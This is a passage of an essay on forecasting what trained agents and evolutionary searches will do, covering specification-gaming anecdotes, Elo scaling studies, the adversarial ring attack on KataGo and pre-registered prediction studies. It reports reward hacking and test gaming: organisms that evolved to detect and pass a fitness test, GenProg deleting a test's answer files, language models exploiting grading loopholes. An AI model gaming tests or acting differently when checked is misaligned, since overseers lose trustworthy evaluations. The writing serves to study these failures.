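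The two collections overlap, since 14 of the entries in Krakovna's list credit Lehman and colleagues. Krakovna's list is also meant to contain only specification gaming, so it cannot show how often surprises are legitimate. Still, neither collection supports the claim that bugs are the main cause. The broader claim is that bugs and bad scores together cause most surprises, and they account for about half of the stories that Lehman and colleagues tell.

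### What happened after the repairs

Lehman and colleagues describe what happened after a repair in nine cases. The repair seems to have worked in five: Sims's towers, his physics errors, Cheney's robots, game characters that had learned to wiggle up walls, and networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Those networks had ignored the food entirely, because the researchers always alternated food and poison, and a network could do perfectly by alternating between eating and not eating. Presenting food and poison in random order solved the problem.

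GenProg's users also succeeded eventually. The other three cases went less smoothly.

William Punch and a group of physicists collaborated on a search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The faulty-setup view may be right that the model had several errors and needed more repairs, but after the first repair nobody could have known how many errors remained.

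Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that didn't move. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, which stopped towers from scoring well by standing still. Some creatures now scored almost ten times higher without jumping, by growing a long pole with a heavy head and flipping over so that the foot rose into the air.

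To study how digital organisms cope with mutations, Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they recognized the test's fixed inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. In response, the organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test and copied faster afterward. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

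This last case fits the faulty-setup view only partly. Each test had a weakness, but the weakness mattered because the population was adapting to the test. Ofria was in effect one side of a coevolutionary contest, like the hiders who locked away the ramps and then had to deal with box surfing. He eventually succeeded, but anyone predicting the outcome after his first repair would have had to consider how the organisms might respond to it, as well as whether the code was correct.

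### Stronger searches and real flaws

Krakovna and colleagues raise another objection to relying on repairs. A very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong specification, while a weaker one may miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. The same setup could therefore seem sound for years and then produce a surprise under a stronger search. On this argument, both the fault and the search's ability to find it cause the surprise, so a lack of surprises under weak search is poor evidence that the setup has no faults.

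This is partly right, since an evolutionary algorithm found a Q\*bert bug that had gone unnoticed through decades of play. Feldt's experience with the aircraft brakes also led him to propose evolution as a way to test software, and his work helped start the field of search-based software engineering. But a search can find a flaw without much intelligence, by trying enough candidates. An agent that finds a flaw also may not be able to use it reliably. The Q\*bert network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs, even though the runs differed only in how the game started.

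Some faults lie outside the simulator, so even a perfect physics simulator would not prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues describe the problem as a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer's simplified picture of the task leaves out something the agent can use. For example, a system that directs road traffic might find a security hole in routing software that its designers had assumed was safe. Krakovna's list includes a real case in which a circuit that was supposed to evolve into an oscillator, which produces its own regular signal, instead became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The US standards agency NIST warns evaluators about loopholes in the tests used to grade AI agents. Some language models have learned to exploit such loopholes.

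Tricks that depend on false physics, however, usually stop working in the real world. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes that robots evolved in simulation tend to become finely tuned to the simulator, including where it differs from reality. Mouret and colleagues measured the effect on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. Over ten runs, the best simulated gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in ten seconds. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 millimeters and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 425 millimeters compared with 55 in simulation.

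A twitching swimmer is harmless outside its simulator, but a mismatch between simulator and reality can be dangerous. Feldt's brake controllers had perfect scores, yet on a real carrier they would have applied an enormous force to the aircraft. Anyone who trusted the simulator would have been badly wrong about both the method and the result.

Mouret and colleagues also tested about 5,500 gaits in simulation and the same number on the robot, covering the range of possible settings. Many gaits worked well in both, and the simulator was accurate for those, but the search often left them for gaits that scored higher because the simulator was wrong about them. The team therefore trained a simple model to estimate, from a gait's simulated behavior, how much the real robot's behavior would differ. The search then looked for gaits that were both fast and predicted to transfer to the robot.

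With only about ten trials on the real robot per run, this produced gaits that performed about equally well in simulation and in reality. They beat every alternative the team tried on the robot, but were still slower than the best possible gaits. The model only had to identify the kinds of movement that the simulator handled badly, not predict which trick the search would find next. Mouret and colleagues argue that this is often easier than predicting how the robot will perform. For instance, if simulated robots sometimes bounce impossibly high when they hit the ground, a limit on height is enough to reject those gaits.

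## The view that results can be foreseen even when methods cannot

Even with a sound simulator and a well-chosen score, people may not know how a trained agent will earn that score. Some people think this matters less than it seems, because a forecaster can know that a strong agent will succeed without knowing what it will do. Most of the evidence for this view comes from board games, as does the counterexample that is hardest to reconcile with it.

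### The argument from stronger players

The argument began when the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much smarter character would think of, and Vinge concluded that our forecasts of the future will fail in the same way once such minds exist.

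Yudkowsky accepts the point about the character but not the conclusion about the future. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he argues that anyone who could predict a stronger chess player's every move would be at least as good a player, because they could simply make the predicted moves themselves. A weaker player therefore can't do it, but can still predict losing. (Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running it. That is no exception, since a person with the copy can also play as well as the program.)

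He uses a thought experiment to show that his confidence about the result doesn't come from adding up guesses about single moves. Suppose that for every position he estimates the probability that Kasparov would make each legal move, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast on every turn would be the same for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

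The reason is that the computer picks its moves at random using his probabilities, so it sometimes makes real mistakes. If he gives moves that look like blunders a combined chance of 5% on each turn, the computer will play at least one of them in 87% of 40-move games. Kasparov sometimes plays such a move too, but usually because it is better than it looks. So an unexpected move should make him more optimistic about his chances if he is playing the computer, but less optimistic if he is playing Kasparov.

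The two opponents differ in that Kasparov is trying to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compares this to being a passenger in a city he doesn't know while a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where they started. To make that prediction, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city.

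Arbital applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves without running it, but they knew it would choose moves by how much each helped it win. The argument doesn't extend to very simple games, where people may already know the best play. An expert at tic-tac-toe can predict a perfect player's result and often its moves.

Yampolskiy (2019) draws a gloomier lesson from the same material. *Unpredictability of AI* opens with quotations from Vinge and Yudkowsky, then presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety. This result is compatible with the view that outcomes can be foreseen, because it concerns the specific actions a system takes. The two positions differ over whether the actions or the outcome matter more, which depends on what the actions could damage.

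### What a rating predicts

The formula behind chess ratings, known as the Elo system, makes this kind of forecast. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. (FIDE's table uses a slightly different curve, which is why it gives 100% for the 750-point gap between the grandmaster and the club player. This formula gives 98.7%.)

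A player's rating predicts results and almost nothing else. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. It doesn't predict the opening or the next move, and two players with the same rating can have opposite styles.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain the formula in terms of playing strength. A player's expected score is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, which gives an expected score of 10/11.

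### How strength grows with computation

A rating describes a program that already exists, so a forecaster who wants to predict the results of next year's program also needs to know how strength grows with training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this in Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play with DeepMind's AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Snapshots of these networks then played each other about 700 million times.

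The agents' strength rose smoothly with training computation, without the sudden jump that Jones had thought a key insight might produce. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 points to the best rating, until the agents played perfectly. The curves for small boards also predicted the curves for larger ones well.

Jones's rule of thumb is that an agent with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time. (At exactly 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, it would win 70% of the time.) Jones compares this to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. A player with ten times as many wins 10 times in 11, which corresponds to a 400-point lead. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares AI agents against this 400-point gain, because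 an agent that gains less from ten times the computation would have done better to make many separate attempts and keep the best.

Neumann and Gros found the same regularity in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. The slopes for these two games were nearly identical, at about 220 points per tenfold increase in computation, which is less than half the slope in Hex. They don't know why. A forecaster therefore has to measure the slope for each game instead of borrowing it from another. They also found that a network's errors on test positions predicted poorly how its strength would grow, so even a closely related measurement may not substitute well for playing games.

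The trend can also reverse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it, so extrapolating from the small networks would have wrongly predicted further improvement. Oware agents trained with different settings got higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached perfect play. Both games tend to end with few pieces left, so the same endings recur often in training. The largest Oware networks got better at these easy endings and forgot some of what they had learned about openings, which matter much more.

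The most thorough test of such forecasts comes from single-agent games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used two procedurally generated games, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. To rate agents that play alone, they ran every agent through the same 1,024 worlds and counted the higher scorer in each as the winner. They then extended the trend in ratings to agents with 100 times as much computation as any used to fit it.

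In both games the new agents fell about 80 points short of the forecast, so they would win about 11 percentage points less often than expected against an opponent at the predicted level. The forecasts were still fairly good given how far they extrapolated. Forecasts based on the raw game scores did much worse.

The ratings didn't show how the agents played. In Craftax, agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting when they learned to enter a dungeon that earned them more reward. During this change, a smaller network briefly did better than a larger one. The change happened at lower budgets than those used for the rating forecast, so it didn't affect that trend. But it is one reason Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers all environments.

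The exact trend hardly matters for some questions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines might keep improving for a very long time, but engines past a certain strength can already beat any human. We can predict the winner of a match between a person and a top engine in 2030 without knowing how much engines will have improved by then.

### Moves that experts did not expect

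Game-playing programs have also produced many new methods. The most famous came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, which estimated the chance of a person playing this one at about 1 in 10,000. A commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, said it wasn't a human move, then called it beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and lost the game.

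The estimate of 1 in 10,000 describes how people usually play, and people can still find moves that rare. DeepMind gives the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. That move won him the game, the only one AlphaGo lost in the match.

The overall result surprised many people too. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but AlphaGo won 4–1. The only professional AlphaGo had publicly beaten was Fan, a much weaker player than Lee, and AlphaGo had improved since then. We can use the argument from stronger players to predict who will win only if we already know who is stronger.

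AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules and self-play alone. In its first published match it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines, which implies a lead of about 100 Elo points. Grandmasters were more interested in how AlphaZero played. It often gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only many moves later, and it often pushed the pawns at the edge of the board toward the enemy king. Players soon copied these ideas, and Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, said that AlphaZero had influenced his style.

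Video games provide similar cases. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, gave a lot of early money and experience to "support" heroes, who usually get little of either so that their teammates can grow stronger. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each at the strategy game StarCraft II. One of them, Dario Wünsch, said it had used strategies he hadn't thought of. The other, Grzegorz Komincz, then beat a new version of AlphaStar that could see only part of the map at a time. He kept landing a few units in its base and withdrawing them, and AlphaStar kept bringing its whole army back to deal with them. Komincz found this weakness during the game, although AlphaStar had learned from far more games than he could ever play.

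In 2019, Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player poker. Surprisingly, it made "donk bets" far more often than they did. A player makes a donk bet by only matching the last bet in one round and then opening the next round with a bet. Experts knew the move, but conventional wisdom treated it as a beginner's error.

Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, provides the opposite case, in which an expert knew the method well but was wrong about the result. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022, partly by bluffing, as good human players do. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, said that its level of play surprised him.

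Experts have since come to understand many of these ideas. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined millions of moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players made better moves, and more new ones, after programs became superhuman. Some concepts take more work to extract. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts missing from human games and kept only those that another network could learn. They then gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles of the same type afterward. The sample was small, and practice may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar methods.

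### The attack on KataGo

So far, the winner has been easier to predict than the moves. The clearest exception is KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). (This is not the Wang who led the work on POET.) The team trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo, by having it play against a frozen copy. The adversary learned only from its own side's moves and used KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

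Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under a set of rules used for computer Go. The trick worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. Adding a simple rule about passing stopped it completely, so the team attacked again with that rule in place.

The second adversary found a weakness that is much harder to repair. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

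The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well beyond human strength. More search time helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary scores 97.3% against KataGo, but it plays terrible Go and loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Based on that score, the Elo formula would rate the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. Since KataGo is far stronger than any professional, the adversary should be almost unbeatable. Jones had named such rock-paper-scissors cycles as the main limitation of Elo ratings, which assume that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C.

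Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo must have weaknesses, because nobody can play a game as complex as Go perfectly, but they chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Other researchers had argued that loops of this kind become rarer as players get better, and KataGo's users, including professionals, had apparently missed the weakness for years. Self-play hadn't exposed it either, probably because a program playing against itself rarely faces such strange moves.

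People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs the same way. People can use the attack because it is a general plan rather than a long sequence of exact moves. KataGo also doesn't react as the trap closes, so the attacker has plenty of time.

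### How the defenses have fared

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Only 0.08% of its practice games started from them, but the original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. One alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the share of games that an attacker won against each defended program when the program searched very deeply, using 65,536 steps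 per move.

| Defense | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. The attacker needed less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. The transformer result suggests that the type of network isn't the cause, which leaves training by self-play as a likely one.

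Defending against one particular attack took little computation, but defending against the next one was always difficult. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how well later versions would resist attacks.

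Nearly all the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring. One exception got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, which set up a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from recapturing. Someone who predicted after 2022 that each defended program would lose to another ring would have been right about all three defenses. The kind of failure could therefore be forecast fairly specifically, even though the forecast from ratings had failed.

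A rating predicts results against opponents like those used to produce it. In coevolution, every party faces opponents that adapt to it, and these may be quite different from those used to rate it. Ratings may still work well when the population contains a wide mix of rivals, but the KataGo case shows that a very high rating alone isn't enough to predict results against an opponent that has adapted.

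### Where there is no winner to predict

The argument from stronger players applies only when a system has a known goal and there is a way to tell whether the system has reached it. Many open-ended systems lack one or both. POET scores each walker on its own course, but a run as a whole has no goal we could expect it to reach.

Knowing the goal may not help us predict results either when two competing sides learn together. In hide-and-seek, knowing each side's goal would not have let anyone predict that the hiders' reward would keep falling. When an agent plays an identical copy of itself, we can predict an even score before training starts, but we can't infer from that score how good either one is.

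The measure of success also has to keep its meaning as the system changes. *When Agents Slow Down* argues that scores on open-ended tasks usually don't keep theirs, and it proposes Elo ratings as a remedy. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a rating only compares agents within a closed group and has no direct connection to the task. A forecaster might correctly predict that next month's designs will beat 90% of today's without knowing whether any of them is useful.

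Supporters of the argument can reply that we don't always need to know the final goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might expect many different agents to gather resources or protect themselves, since doing so helps with almost any goal. Such forecasts are useful, though they are usually about broad kinds of behavior. They may also fail for a search that rewards novelty, where an agent could do well by behaving in ways that are no use for anything else.

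Side effects are a more serious gap. The passenger's prediction of reaching the airport on time would be just as correct if the driver ran red lights or hit a cyclist on the way. The passenger doesn't worry about this because the driver is a friend who presumably cares about cyclists too, but that is a separate assumption, which the friend's skill at reaching airports doesn't support.

In chess, the rules limit what a program can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine every move a strong program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Outside games, people may not know all the rules that matter. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to showing someone from the 11th century the blueprint of an air conditioner in advance. They might not recognize it as a way to cool a room.

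Someone who knew that GenProg's search favored high test scores could have predicted a perfect score, but not that a candidate would get it by deleting the test's answer files. This fits the view that results can be foreseen even when methods cannot, but the prediction would have missed what mattered, because the method caused the damage. People who approve a system that designs its own successors face a similar problem. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that they must decide without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

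A forecaster can treat a side effect as another result to predict, for example by asking whether the answer files will still exist at the end. This is often easier than predicting the whole method, and a test can check the prediction. But someone has to think of the question first, and GenProg's users had no particular reason to ask about the files before they disappeared.

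## How much a collection of surprising stories can prove

GenProg's deleted files, the elbow-walking robot and Tierra's parasites come from one collection of anecdotes, which its editors use to argue that evolving systems are inherently surprising. How much such a collection can prove depends on how its stories were gathered.

### How the editors found their stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They chose 32 anecdotes from the 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, which gave people a reason to send in their best story. The accounts are first-hand and fact-checked, so they are more reliable than the versions that had circulated by word of mouth.

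The collection is good evidence that surprises happen to many groups using different software. The editors go further and conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". Their evidence can't support this, because they asked for surprising experiments and didn't count the ones that went as expected.

Surprises could also be common among researchers even if few runs produce them. If, to invent a figure, 1% of runs surprised the person who started them, someone who did 300 runs in a career would have a 95% chance of at least one surprise. Nearly everyone in the field would then have a story to tell. It is also unclear what to count, since OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment could be one project, three runs with different seeds, or nearly 500 million games.

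### An example with invented numbers

An editor's list of 100 surprising stories would look the same whether the stories came from 10,000 experiments, 1% of which surprised someone, or from 200 experiments, half of which did.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a reader's mind about these two rates:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if half of experiments surprise) / (probability of the evidence if 1% do)

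Suppose a reader initially considers the two rates equally likely, and the field has run about 10,000 experiments. The lower rate would produce about 100 surprises and the higher one about 5,000. An editor who asks around should be able to find 32 good stories in either case. If the chance of collecting such a list is 90% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one, the list multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by only 1.1.

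The reader would learn much more by picking five experiments at random and asking how many of them had surprised anyone.

| Evidence | Probability if 1% surprise | Probability if half surprise | Reader's confidence in the higher rate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of 32 good stories | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| Two surprises in five random experiments | 0.1% | 31% | 99.7% |
| No surprises in five random experiments | 95% | 3% | 3% |

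A list of stories can still rule out very low rates of surprise. If only one experiment in a million were surprising, 10,000 experiments would probably not have produced a single story. A reader who knew the total number of experiments could learn far more from the list. If the field had run only 200, we would expect two surprises at a rate of 1%, so 100 stories would almost certainly mean that the true rate was much higher.

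### Which surprises people hear about

Striking cases spread easily. A tower that falls over to win a race makes a better video than a walker that slowly improves. The editors then picked the best of the stories people sent them, so the published ones are probably stranger than a typical surprise.

But Lehman and colleagues also say that most surprises never reach print. A surprise often gets in the way of the question researchers are trying to answer, so they fix the bug and move on. Many scientists also think that a subjective experience such as surprise doesn't belong in a paper, and articles usually present only the final, successful experiments. The organizers of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS describe a similar problem with negative results, which researchers often leave out, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same experiments. As a remedy, the workshop tried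 having reviewers judge a paper's plan before anyone ran the experiments.

Some stories in the collection were nearly lost. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, noticed that some simulated organisms kept making a substance that helped their neighbors but lowered their own fitness, even after he and his colleagues increased the fitness penalty. He found that the genes for the substance overlapped with genes the organisms needed, so mutations could rarely remove one without damaging the other. Frénoy thought this was probably a quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that natural genomes have overlapping genes too.

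Carole Knibbe, who worked with the same software, complained to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor that her only clear result was a trivial link between mutation rate and genome size. He told her it was a scoop, because the link also held for the noncoding part of the genome, which no model had predicted. If she had met someone else that day, the surprise might have gone unrecorded.

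So the record exaggerates surprise in one way and understates it in another. Nobody has measured either effect, and we have no reason to assume they cancel out. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them. This would give a rough rate, though it would depend on people's memories.

### Hindsight

A reader who has just learned that Sims's score counted falling as travel may find the falling towers obvious. This is hindsight bias, which makes people underrate surprises. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found it in people who had been told the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's page on replications of their study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists one, with 608 participants. It succeeded, with a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

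Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment has replicated less well. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications and one successful one. However, in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff says that researchers have since found the bias in many other experiments and in real-world settings such as medical diagnosis and patent evaluation. The bias is probably real, but none of these studies measured how strongly it affects people who read about evolved robots.

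Lehman and colleagues warn their readers about hindsight, but the warning may not help much, since Fischhoff reports that such warnings have no discernible effect. Helping readers reconstruct what they knew beforehand might work better.

Experimenters can also misremember how surprised they were. Lehman and colleagues consider them well placed to report their own surprise, but some were recalling work from the 1990s. Hindsight would make them remember less surprise than they had felt, while wanting to tell a good story would make them remember more. In the essay *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky writes that a model should be judged by how much probability it gave to what actually happened. Because people tend to remember that probability as higher than it was, he concludes that they have to write down their predictions in advance.

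### Whose expectations failed

The stories differ in how definite the researchers' expectations were. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers reasoned that even the best one would have to go one step too far. In one run, an organism evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The researchers' expectation was specific and had a reason behind it, but it was wrong. The hide-and-seek team was also wrong to believe that ramp defense would be the last stage.

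In other cases, the outcome had not occurred to anyone. Students in a 1997 class wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One player, a neural network evolved for the game, learned to make a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The other students had never considered the danger of such a move. In another case, a search for better optical systems produced a design that met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 meters thick. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often don't think to forbid solutions they would find ridiculous.

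An outcome nobody had thought of shows only that the forecasters' list of possibilities was incomplete, which is likely in any complicated environment, whereas the failure of a carefully considered forecast shows that somebody misunderstood the system. Forecasters can allow for an incomplete list by setting aside some probability for outcomes they haven't thought of. A student who had given such outcomes a 30% chance before the tournament would have made a reasonable forecast without being able to describe the memory trick.

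Sometimes the people who were surprised knew little about the method. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer couldn't invent even something as simple as a table. His program then evolved several working designs, and a table built from one of them has been in use for nearly two decades. The designers were wrong, but Bentley had thought the idea worth trying.

### Forecasts written before the run

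Forecasts recorded before a run, with a probability for each outcome, would be much better evidence. At least some of the forecasters would be people who had not helped build the system. Researchers would report every run and score the forecasts separately for the result, the kind of behavior and the method.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average of 0.146 for a public tournament on AI benchmarks and milestones, which shows that outside forecasters can do better than chance at predicting results.

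Several of the following studies meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them or involves coevolution. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closest. Metoyer trained single agents on small grid worlds, where they had to complete tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The agents also earned a limited reward for satisfying simulated needs, and some had an action that satisfied all of them at once. Metoyer made predictions before each of four rounds of tests and reported all 94 of them, counting every seed. Sixty came true, 32 failed, and two could not be resolved.

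Metoyer correctly predicted that the shortcut would keep agents from learning the task. On the door task, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the shortcut and 71 of 80 succeeded without it. Other predictions were far off. When each use of the shortcut subtracted 0.1 points, Metoyer expected 3 of 20 runs to succeed, but all 20 did. Metoyer also expected agents in a second task to keep dropping and picking up the key for extra reward in as many as 12 of 20 runs, but by the end of training no run met the study's definition of this behavior.

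The predictions became more accurate from round to round:

| Round (the first was exploratory) | Predictions that could be scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 19 |
| 5 | 35 | 26 |

This fits the remark by Lehman and colleagues that experience improves researchers' intuitions, but the later predictions may also have been easier. Many of them overlapped. Metoyer grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 14 held up.

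Metoyer had built the shortcut, so these forecasts were about how agents would use a known exploit. We can't use them to estimate how often training turns up one that nobody has thought of. Metoyer also made all the forecasts and self-reported the dates on which they were fixed. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, has the same weakness, because its predictions were registered only in the project's own records.

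How many predictions come true also depends on how hard they were. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, lists 28 scored predictions, of which 19 came true. That is about the same share as Metoyer's, but the paper calls the count "bookkeeping, not a success rate" because some predictions were stricter than others.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers and estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had set. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including the least promising. Four of the experiments tested the same idea. Reviewers thought all four results supported it, but only the three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed. The fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed.

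The agents' forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the original paper and the experiment descriptions. Designing an experiment therefore gave the agents no clear advantage in predicting its result.

Written forecasts can also expose a wrong explanation. In an early draft of *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), the researchers suggested that some agents failed because their actions became less random late in training. They predicted in writing that agents with a fixed amount of randomness would keep a good solution. These agents didn't, even when the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter. Without that test, they might have published the wrong explanation.

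Forecasts of timing can succeed. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when a known ability would appear in separate training runs of a language model. In a blind test, the predicted ranges contained the actual time in all 10 new runs. This is encouraging, but a method that was right only 80% of the time would still get all 10 right in about one such test in nine.

Other studies have tested predictions of what an agent will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people who watched part of an agent's path guessed its next action much more accurately after reading a good explanation of its behavior. The agent was the same both times, so the difference came from what people knew about it.

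*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) describes a network that controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. Alex Turner and his colleagues each recorded predictions about what the mouse would do, then put the cheese elsewhere. They correctly predicted that the mouse would be less likely to go for cheese that was farther away in a straight line, even after allowing for walking distance. They also expected it to be less likely to choose the cheese when it had to decide far from the corner, but after allowing for the other distances, it was more likely to. A simple formula based on four distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would.

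Perhaps the team's most striking discovery was that they could often send the mouse to a chosen spot by changing a single number inside the network. Turner had a hunch that this would work, but he tried it "in a fit of passion" before recording a prediction.

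## Whether the same surprises return when the search is run again

People who fail to foresee a behavior in the first run of a search may still be able to predict it in the second. Having seen it once lets them expect it again if it appears in every run, but helps little if it depended on an accident, such as one lucky mutation.

Two or three runs are usually too few to tell these cases apart. The hide-and-seek team reported the same stages for all three seeds, but a behavior that occurs in only 37% of runs would still appear in all three runs about one time in 20.

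### Replaying digital evolution

In 1989 the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" from some point in the past, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, recall that Gould thought nobody could do the experiment. With software, a researcher can easily do it by running the same program again with a different random seed.

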